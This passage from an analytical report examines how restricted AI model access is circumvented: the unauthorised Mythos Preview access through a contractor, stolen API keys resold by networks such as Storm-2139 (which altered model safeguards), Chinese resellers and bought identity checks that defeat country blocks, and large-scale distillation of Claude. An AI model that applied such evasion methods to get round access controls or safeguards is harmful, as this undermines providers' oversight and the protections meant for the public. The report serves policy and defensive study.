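| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
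| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence in the upper tiers. For example, a security firm that wants Red Team Access can offer a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

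The company seems to rely more on trust when judging an applicant's own security. Organisations must attest that they meet its requirements, which in the upper tiers include background checks and control over the devices staff use. A careless manager may sign the attestation without checking it.

### How many people stand behind one approval

Anthropic approves an organisation, whose administrator then decides which employees get access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an estimate by David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through about 40 companies. The estimate is plausible given the companies' size.

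The more people a developer approves, the more likely it is that one of them will let an outsider in. Suppose that 50 organisations each have 75 users, and that each user has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year. The chance that at least one of the 3,750 users does so is 1 − 0.9999^3,750, or about 31 per cent. With 200 organisations and 15,000 users, it rises to about 78 per cent. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, and the calculation ignores the fact that real people influence one another, but a developer that quadruples its list of partners would still need much more careful users to keep the risk the same.

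Governments may also distinguish between people in the same organisation. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two later models for all foreign nationals, including employees inside the United States, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). An approved American company could then have had both permitted and forbidden users.

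A list of approved customers also leaves out the developer's suppliers, whose staff may need to use a model before any customer does.

### Mythos Preview's first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April. The forum's members look for information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic and had permission to use some of those models for that work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined this person's access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI.

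Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that attackers got into Mercor through compromised outside software and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Anthropic's restriction therefore depended on a company that evaluated its models, on Mercor, which recruited AI trainers, and on the developers of software that Mercor used.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it had the model. The evidence about what it did with the model is weaker. Bloomberg's unnamed source said that the members wanted to play with new models without causing damage, and that they had asked Mythos Preview for things like simple websites and avoided cybersecurity, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. In the extract reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized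 Users*, the source appears to be the contractor's worker, who has an interest in describing the group as harmless. Still, none of these reports links the group to an attack.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, according to CBS News's *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It said it had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It did not confirm the source's claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The company does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) deals with separate incidents during safety tests, some of which began with a misconfigured test at a supplier.

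It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg did. The members reportedly still had access when the story appeared, two weeks after the launch.

Lindner thought that a leak "was bound to happen" with so many people at the partner companies. He may be right about the general risk, but the reported leak came through one of Anthropic's contractors, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented it. He also said that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so, but that is a guess. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit a contractor's worker, but the forum's success is no evidence that one did.

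The Next Web attributes the failure to a gap between Anthropic's controls and its supplier's. This fits the reports, although the developer decides what a supplier's login can access. If the contractor's worker had had access only to the models in the current assignment, the information from Mercor would have been of little use. The claim about other unreleased models, if true, suggests that the worker's access was much too broad.

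Anthropic's marketing may have encouraged outsiders to try to get in. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that it was effectively a challenge to do so. Breaking a rule to show off a skill is what Reason calls an optimising violation, and a rule that keeps people away from a famous new model is especially tempting to those who do this.

### Keys left in public

Anyone who wants to use AI at somebody else's expense can also look for an API key. Programmers sometimes leave one in a project they upload to GitHub, a website for sharing code. If they delete the key from the latest version, it is still in the earlier versions, which GitHub also keeps. Other programmers put a key into the code of a web page, which every visitor's browser downloads.

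For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched 10 million web pages for such mistakes. They found 1,748 different credentials, for 14 services, on nearly 10,000 pages. Some had been exposed for years. The services include cloud and payment companies, so these figures reflect how people handle keys in general, not the number of exposed AI keys.

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed keys, reports much larger numbers in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. It counted about 29 million new keys, passwords and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. Secrets for AI services rose by 81 per cent, to about 1.3 million. GitGuardian profits when people worry about this problem. A secret it detects may no longer work, and it counts many more types of secret than the academic study did. The growth in AI secrets is therefore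 more informative than the total, and it is unsurprising given how many more people are building software on AI models.

Thieves react to exposed keys faster than owners do. In 2025 Entro Security, another company in this business, deliberately exposed keys to Amazon's cloud service, through which customers can use AI models. Strangers first tried the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the quickest case. When Meli, McNiece and Reaves tracked exposed secrets on GitHub for *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), 81 per cent were still there after 16 days. Their study predates the rush to build on AI models, but people still forget about files that contain secrets.

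### How thieves sell access, and the Storm-2139 case

A thief can sell a key outright, but the buyer may copy it and the owner may cancel it the next day. Some thieves therefore keep a stock of keys on their own server and sell access to it. The server forwards each buyer's requests with a key that still works, so the buyer never sees the key and hardly notices when one stops working. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, described this trade in *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025). Users of one such server ran up nearly $50,000 in charges within four and a half days, while a month's access to another cost $30.

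The owners of stolen keys get the bill, unless the provider waives it. They may also come under suspicion, because the provider's records show the requests coming from their accounts. Some access resellers instead open their own accounts to serve customers in blocked countries, but this also makes it hard for the provider to tell who is making the requests.

The best-documented case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' API keys to reach its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The customers were several companies, some of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. That December, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It admitted in its complaint that it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys, but alleged a pattern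 of systematic theft.

In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that members of the network had collected customers' credentials from public sources, altered what the AI services would do, and resold access with instructions for producing harmful material. Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted and supplied it; and users, who produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things. Customers who carelessly published their keys had thus helped strangers get past both the restriction on who could have an account and the safeguards on what the model would do.

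The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. According to Masada, members then began to blame one another, some of them in messages to Microsoft's lawyers. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whom it did not name because prosecutors might want to investigate them.

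Nearly all of this account comes from Microsoft, which had an interest in presenting itself as the victim of organised criminals rather than as a company whose safeguards had failed. The seizure did happen, though, and it probably did more immediate good than any judgment could, since an American court can't easily collect damages from someone in Iran. But a website is easy to replace, and the supply of exposed keys didn't depend on this network.

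### What each defence can stop

Since 2024, GitHub has by default blocked uploads to public projects when it recognises a key in them, although the programmer can override the block. It also reports exposed keys to many of the companies that issued them, and some, including Anthropic, then cancel the key automatically. These measures deal well with slips and lapses because nobody has to notice or admit the mistake. They don't cover the many other places where people leave keys.

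Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage when their owners lose them. Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a key found in a year-old project no longer works, but a thief who finds one after 17 minutes still has the rest of the week to use it. From 15 December 2026 the Defense Access tier no longer allows API keys, and the two upper tiers already require customers to turn them off in Anthropic's console. Instead, the customer's software can prove its identity to the provider each time and receive a temporary credential. The programmer then has no lasting key to publish, though an intruder who controls the customer's server can still request new credentials.

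When people log in themselves, a provider can tie the login to a device. Individual members of OpenAI's programme have needed a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey contains a secret that stays on the device and proves the user's identity without being typed in, so a criminal who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't log in. Members who refuse the passkey keep ChatGPT but lose their special access. Even with a passkey, a member can log in and let a friend use the keyboard, or pass on the friend's questions.

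Access logs are more useful against willing members, if the developer compares their requests with the job for which it granted access. The Mythos group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks because it expected Anthropic to watch for them. But a contractor's evaluator who spends two weeks building simple websites is behaving oddly, even though each request is harmless. The developer also needs to keep the logs, and Anthropic generally requires customers in its programme to accept this. Some customers have good reason to object, because their requests may describe flaws they have not yet fixed in their own systems, which would be very useful to a thief.

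OpenAI's terms for business customers hold them responsible for everything done with their approved credentials, forbid them to share or resell access, and require them to report suspected misuse immediately. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. This liability gives companies good reason to guard their keys, but it may also make managers hesitate to report a missing one. To get earlier warnings, a provider could promise more lenient treatment to customers who report promptly.

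None of these rules binds a developer's own suppliers unless the developer writes similar ones for them. It could require a separate login for each worker, access only to the models in the current assignment, and notice within hours when the supplier suffers a breach or a worker leaves. An insider programme that covers only the developer's employees would have missed the contractor's worker in the Mythos case. Narrow permissions are probably the most valuable of these rules, because they limit what a worker can reach even when the supplier has hired the wrong person. But the developer has to update them for every new assignment, and an administrator with a long queue will be tempted to give each contractor access to everything.

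## How well do country blocks keep people from using a model?

Both governments and providers impose country blocks. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. OpenAI refuses service in China, Russia and Iran, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, its family of models, in China. Researchers have measured how people responded to the Italian ban and to OpenAI's refusals. Nobody seems to have done the same for Anthropic's block, but there is good reporting on the trade that gets round it.

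### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The ban, which the authority justified on privacy grounds, came with almost no warning, so economists could compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries just before and just after it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) made a first attempt in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, following the public activity of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of releasing a new version of some software on a given day fell by about half from its usual 2.4 per cent on the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Users in Italy who listed no organisation showed no such drop, and total activity did not change measurably in either group.

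Many Italians looked for a way round the ban by searching for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched without the ban. Search interest was 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and 21 points above it on average over the week. These are points on Google's relative scale, so they don't show what share of Italians searched for a VPN. Use of the hardest-to-block part of an anonymity network rose by roughly 10 per cent.

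Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaced their earlier paper, analysed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no overall effect on output. Italians with newer accounts were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down. The halving of releases is therefore not a reliable estimate of the ban's effect.

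The rise in searches appears in both versions, so many Italians probably started looking for a way round the ban within one working day. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use, so the number who found one is unknown. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, and some programmers may have switched to GitHub's AI assistant, which the ban did not cover.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, explains that if some Italians kept using ChatGPT, comparing Italy with its neighbours will underestimate the effect of losing access, because the Italian average includes people who never lost it. A small measured effect may mean that ChatGPT made little difference to programmers, or that the ban kept few of them out.

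### ChatGPT in scientific papers

OpenAI's refusals have lasted much longer than Italy's ban did, so people have had more time to find a way around them. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in preprints, the papers that scientists post online before journals accept them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They applied it to preprints in biology, medicine, computing, physics and other fields.

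By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22 per cent of preprints from China, against 11 per cent from countries where OpenAI offered the service. Scientists who write English as a second language have more use for a tool that polishes it, which might explain the difference, so Bao and colleagues also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Over the whole period, which ended in March 2024, use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries where OpenAI did not offer the service.

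Some of these scientists may have used other chatbots, so the researchers looked separately at the weeks from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to early February 2023, when it had no major public rival. They found no significant difference between countries with and without access, but the estimate is imprecise. In the sample that includes computing and physics, it ranges from about 4.6 points lower use in blocked countries to half a point higher. Only a few per cent of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT at that stage, so the block could have kept out a large share of users in the first two months without the study detecting it.

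Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction "has proven ineffective in science". Their figures do show that it failed to keep many Chinese scientists away from ChatGPT for long. They can't show how many more would have used it without the restriction, because there is no comparable case of China with legal access. The classifier was also applied only to abstracts, so it misses scientists who use ChatGPT for code or ideas but write their own prose. And scientists have unusually strong reasons to get round a block, since their careers depend on publishing in English.

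The block was also fairly easy to get round at the time. A new user needed a phone number and an internet connection from a permitted country, and people in blocked countries could buy both. OpenAI took further action in July 2024, after the period covered by the study's data.

### Anthropic's block on China, measure by measure

Anthropic asks new customers for a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). One person can supply all of these to another, and merchants now sell foreign phone numbers, cards and complete accounts. Chinese shopping apps have listed access to Claude for sale since 2025. In April 2026, Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person. Qian hints that this is because users in China connect through Singapore, which is plausible, though Singapore's many technology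 companies could also explain it.

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended its block to organisations controlled from a country where it doesn't sell, wherever they operate. These include any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters there, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to improve competing models. It acknowledged that Chinese companies had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

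A company that loses its account this way can still buy access from a reseller, and Qian lists businesses among resellers' customers in 2026. She does not say how many of these businesses turned to resellers because of the ownership rule, or whether any were large.

In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring identity checks from some users, saying this would help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, so a reseller needs either a convincing forgery or a real person holding a real card. Qian writes that the market offers both. Francis Cheng, a Hong Kong journalist who investigated the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026, cites a count by an Indonesian publication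 on 8 November, which found that 16 online sellers had posted 28 offers of help with Claude's identity checks, with prices starting at 65 yuan (about $10).

Many users never face a check. Qian mentions that she herself can still use Claude in mainland China through a VPN without triggering one.

Another update to Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that eligibility depends on where users are and who owns their company, and that connecting from an unsupported area or reselling access can lead to an identity check. Users reported different results. One passed a check with a Chinese passport but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, then lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports, possibly because they live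 abroad. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so nobody outside the company can tell which result is typical.

Eighteen days after the new policy took effect, at least one online shop was still advertising Claude accounts and identity checks. Brokers were recruiting Indonesians before the policy, so it did not create that business. It is too early to say whether the policy has made accounts more expensive or shorter-lived.

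### How the resale trade works

Chinese users call an access reseller's service a "transfer station". The server is abroad and the reseller supplies the account, so customers don't need a VPN or a foreign card. They pay in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app.

The reseller depends on suppliers. Some register or buy accounts in bulk, and others provide phone numbers, payment cards or people to pass identity checks. Technical specialists study Anthropic's software to learn how it detects abuse. The reseller combines all this into a service, spreads requests across many accounts and replaces the ones that Anthropic bans. Its customers include individual programmers, students, professors, businesses and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. The trade operates fairly openly. In one ordinary Beijing office building, six of roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant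 quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

Resold access to Claude is often much cheaper than official access, although smuggled goods normally cost more than legal ones. Providers charge API customers by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Qian reports that resellers usually charge one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. At the exchange rate in Cheng's article, that is about 15 per cent of the official price, and some resellers charge 10 per cent or less.

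Qian gives three explanations. The first is that resellers get access cheaply. They collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, buy other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts meant for companies or universities. They also split Anthropic's $200-a-month Max subscription among several customers, because its flat fee covers far more use than $200 would buy through the API. To charge a tenth of the official rate and still recover the fee, a reseller would have to get $2,000 worth of use out of each subscription. Some resellers also use accounts bought with stolen credit cards, which cost them almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how many resellers do this.

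Resellers can also cheat customers by passing off a cheaper model as the expensive one or by inflating the number of tokens. Some of the extra tokens are a side effect of switching accounts. When a conversation moves to a new account, the provider no longer has the earlier part stored, so the customer pays full price for it again.

The last explanation is that resellers sell their customers' conversations. Every question and answer passes through the reseller's server, and records of programmers solving real problems with Claude would be useful for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Qian cites several Chinese developers who say that resellers use access to attract customers and make their profit from the records, but she found no proof of systematic sales. She thinks that prices as low as a tenth depend on this income, but stolen cards or a cheap substitute model could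 reduce a reseller's costs just as much.

Closing one seller changes little because almost nobody runs the whole supply chain. If Anthropic bans a reseller's accounts, the merchants still have other accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude. Qian says a replacement service can be running within hours. Starting one takes little skill. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, which sold access to various companies' models, and found that 11 ran on free software made for redistributing access. Chinese law may also keep sellers small, because it requires AI services to register. Small unregistered services mostly escape punishment, but the risk increases as they grow.

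### What a borrowed identity costs

Anthropic offers Claude in Indonesia, so an Indonesian can open an account and pass the identity check with genuine documents. Cheng found teams from Chinese resellers travelling through Sumatra and Java to recruit people to do this for customers in China. A 24-year-old woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for opening an account and buying a subscription with a card and an email address that brokers supplied. A university student recruited about 20 people. For each completed job, the recruit kept 30,000 rupiah (about $1.63) and the student kept 20,000. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

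On 30 November one online shop was charging $180 a month for a Max account, plus a one-time fee of $20 for an identity check. If its recruits earned what the student's did, they received about 8 per cent of the $20. The account cost only 10 per cent less than Anthropic charges, and far more than access through a transfer station. This is probably because the buyer uses Claude directly, so the seller can't substitute another model and finds it harder to collect the conversations.

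The cost the check adds for the buyer depends on how long the account lasts. In the table, the buyer is assumed to pay for a month upfront, get no refund after a ban and need a new check for each new account.

| How long each account lasts | Rent per month of use | Identity checks per month of use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $180 | $3 | $183 |
| One month | $180 | $20 | $200 |
| One week | $780 | $87 | $867 |

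An identity check that the buyer passes once is a minor expense. A ban after a week makes Claude more than four times as expensive, mostly because the buyer loses the rest of the month's rent. Identity checks are therefore a much better deterrent if Anthropic keeps watching an account after it passes. One seller warned customers that Anthropic might ban an account straight after the check, and offered no refund. Cheng found no data on how long rented accounts typically last, so it is unclear which row best matches most buyers' experience.

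The brokers built on an existing trade. Cryptocurrency exchanges also check identities, and people have been selling ways through those checks since at least 2019, when an investor in Beijing paid 600 yuan (about $90) for somebody else's documents. By 2024 recruiters were offering Indonesians less than $2 to verify an account. The first figure is the price a customer paid and the second is the pay offered to a worker, so the price may have fallen less than it appears. One broker told Cheng that the Claude work went mostly to "the same people overseas" who had done his crypto checks.

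### What buyers receive

Customers of these resellers can't easily tell whether the answers they get come from the model named. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, therefore audited the services they had found. They had started their search with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one reseller. The team then searched public code for the resellers' addresses, and eventually found 17 services and 187 research papers that relied on them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where official access is restricted, such as China.

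The team chose three popular services and, at each, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They sent each model questions designed to reveal its habits and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one the customer had paid for. One service sold OpenAI's GPT-5 at the official price, but the answers it returned resembled those of a small open-weight model.

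False alarms can't explain these results. When the team tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest ones. At that rate, less than one false alarm would be expected in 24 cases. But failing the test doesn't always mean that users get a worse model, since in four of the 11 failures the match was a larger or newer model from the same company.

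On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82 per cent right through the official API but only about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. The identity test still matched the resellers' model to Gemini-2.5-flash every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the genuine model but reduced its reasoning before answering to save money. A customer could therefore get dangerous medical advice even after confirming that the model was genuine.

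The audit found no relation between price and accuracy, although 24 cases are too few to rule one out. It took place between September and December 2025 and did not include Claude. Its 45.83 per cent failure rate comes from three services, and the rate for resold Claude in 2026 could be higher or lower.

### Who gets hurt

Some buyers get nothing. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Claude Max account and found that someone had already changed the password. He was still waiting for a refund when Cheng wrote about him. Buyers have little chance of enforcing a claim, because the owners of 15 of the 17 services in the CISPA audit did not properly identify themselves. Four of the services had closed before the team wrote up its results. Buyers who do get access hand their code and questions to a stranger, and Qian reports warnings of fraud and even blackmail.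 Scientists who publish results from a substituted model mislead their readers, perhaps without knowing it.

People who lend their identities remain at risk long after the job ends. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a contractor, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, may use them only for verification and preventing fraud, and must delete them within set limits. These rules don't bind a broker who keeps copies. Qian warns that criminals could use the same faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes. She doesn't describe a case, but that is a lot to risk for $1.63. Bagong Suyanto, an Indonesian sociologist, told Cheng that people in informal work often care only about getting paid. Few of them have probably been told enough to weigh the risk.

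When a request comes through a reseller, the provider can't tell who sent it. Anthropic sees the reseller's server and perhaps the name of an Indonesian villager. It can ban the account, but the person who sent the request can continue through another. Someone planning an attack could also spread innocent-looking questions over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Claude still runs on machines Anthropic controls, and its safeguards can still block a request, so Qian goes too far when she writes that the reseller, and not the provider, controls how the model runs for these users.

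### Are the blocks worth having?

Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy which suggests that bans may discourage casual users even when they don't stop committed ones. Defenders of country blocks can make the same argument, since most people are not determined to get round them. The low prices in China weaken this argument, because a casual user there may pay less than a legal customer elsewhere. But the service is unreliable, may record everything and may not be Claude, which is a real drawback for someone who needs correct answers.

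Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image company with four employees, shows how much of this cost a keen user will accept. He told Cheng that he usually needs six or seven Claude Max accounts at a time and has lost nearly 20 to bans. Even if each had cost $200 and been banned immediately, he would have lost about $4,000. He says buying another account made sense because a programmer earning about $7,500 a month could not solve some of his problems. He began to reconsider only in November 2026, when a new Gemini model solved a problem that Claude could not. Google did not offer Gemini in China either when Bao and colleagues wrote in 2024. If that is still so, Liu would be swapping one blocked American model for another, and Anthropic would have lost a customer without stopping him from using American AI.

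Blocks probably work better against large companies. A company the size of Tencent would struggle to explain to its lawyers, auditors and foreign partners why its engineers send confidential code to an anonymous reseller. It also needs a steady service for thousands of staff, which is hard to build from accounts that may stop working. Ownership is easier to check than a user's location because many companies have to disclose it. Deterrence is therefore plausible, but no published figures show how much use of Claude by large Chinese companies fell after September 2025. Even a delay of some months may be useful if the aim is to stay ahead of competitors.

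Qian objects that blocks create a profitable market for anyone who can get round them. China's internet censorship made it profitable to sell VPNs, and identity checks have made it profitable to sell faces and documents. Fraudsters can use the resulting networks as easily as programmers can, and a terrorist could use them to hide from a provider. She is right that this harm should be considered when judging the blocks, and the Indonesian recruits are good evidence of it. But people in the crypto trade were buying identities years before Anthropic asked for any, so Anthropic's checks have added to an existing market. Her argument is also much stronger against blocks on individuals than against the ownership rule, because a barred company can't get round that rule just by paying a villager to hold up an ID card.

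## Can a rival copy a model's abilities by using it?

A company that gets round a country block can use the answers it receives to train its own model. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require a copy of the original model's weights. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on a huge scale, and the US government has taken up the complaint. The accusers describe the unauthorised use in some detail but have much less evidence of how far it improved the laboratories' own models.

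### From answers to a new model

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) calls the stronger model the "teacher" and the one that trains on its answers the "student". Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. It writes 100,000 descriptions of faults and sends them to the teacher. It discards any repair that fails a test and trains the student on the rest. The student predicts the next token from the fault and the start of the teacher's answer, and training adjusts its weights to make the token the teacher produced more likely. After enough examples, the student can also repair similar faults that the company never sent to the teacher.

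Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic considers these transcripts the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. They show the student how to approach a problem, which teaches it more than the answer alone would. A company can also use the teacher to invent exercises or mark the student's attempts. The student then learns through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which training favours whatever earns high marks.

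The student model mostly learns the skills that the rival asks the original model to demonstrate. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that a rival can use all its requests to copy one valuable ability. A student model trained on software repairs may gain little in medicine. The rival also needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from, whereas someone who steals the original model's weights already has a finished product.

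Safeguards may not carry over at all. Training on the teacher's answers doesn't reproduce the filters around it, and the student learns to refuse only if its training includes refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. This is plausible, although the student's developer can add its own safeguards, as well as other limits. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects.

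Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about permission and access. Anthropic says the laboratories broke its terms of service and got round its country block.

### Sixteen million exchanges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. The laboratories gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

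That is an average of almost 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not give dates for the campaigns, but over a month that would be about 23 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Some accounts must have been much busier. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and even 999 accounts would have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

An account used to copy a model can look ordinary on its own. Anthropic published an approximation of one common prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send that. Suppose a laboratory sends 20,000 variations of it through 500 accounts. Each account sends only 40, so an investigator would have to compare accounts to see that they are all sending nearly the same request, aimed at the same narrow skill. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts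 also shared payment methods and sent their requests with coordinated timing.

Anthropic compared IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), details attached to the requests, and the servers involved to work out who was behind the accounts. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic says the request details matched public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Together with the repetitive prompts, this quick switch suggests an organised effort to collect the newest abilities, though the speed alone would prove little because keen programmers also switch quickly.

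Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions but did not publish the records behind them. The methods also matter for other customers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports one X user's remark that the company seemed to be announcing how easily it can identify its users.

### Alibaba, and questions passed on to Claude

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. It involved more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter described in Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic had taken the complaint to senators and White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic published its next threat report, *Detecting and countering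 misuse of AI* (2026), on 10 September. By then the company was accusing seven Chinese laboratories and attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The daily averages in the table assume that every account lasted for the whole campaign.

| Accusation | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
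|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Almost 700 | Unknown |
| June: Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 | About 26 |
| September: Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 | About 470 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. Oddly, the second count has far fewer accounts and far more traffic, which may reflect how Anthropic grouped the accounts. An account that sends 470 requests a day is conspicuous, though a programmer whose agent works all day might send as many. These accounts also all used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

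Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its responses as training data. It counted over 12 million such exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days in July, about 80 times the total it had reported in February. Real customers ask varied questions, which makes this traffic harder to recognise than repetitive queries. If Anthropic is right, these customers didn't know their questions were going to an American company. Some questions contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies, and The Tribune reports that one, linked to China's army, sought an analysis of surveillance camera footage.

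### Washington accuses, Beijing replies

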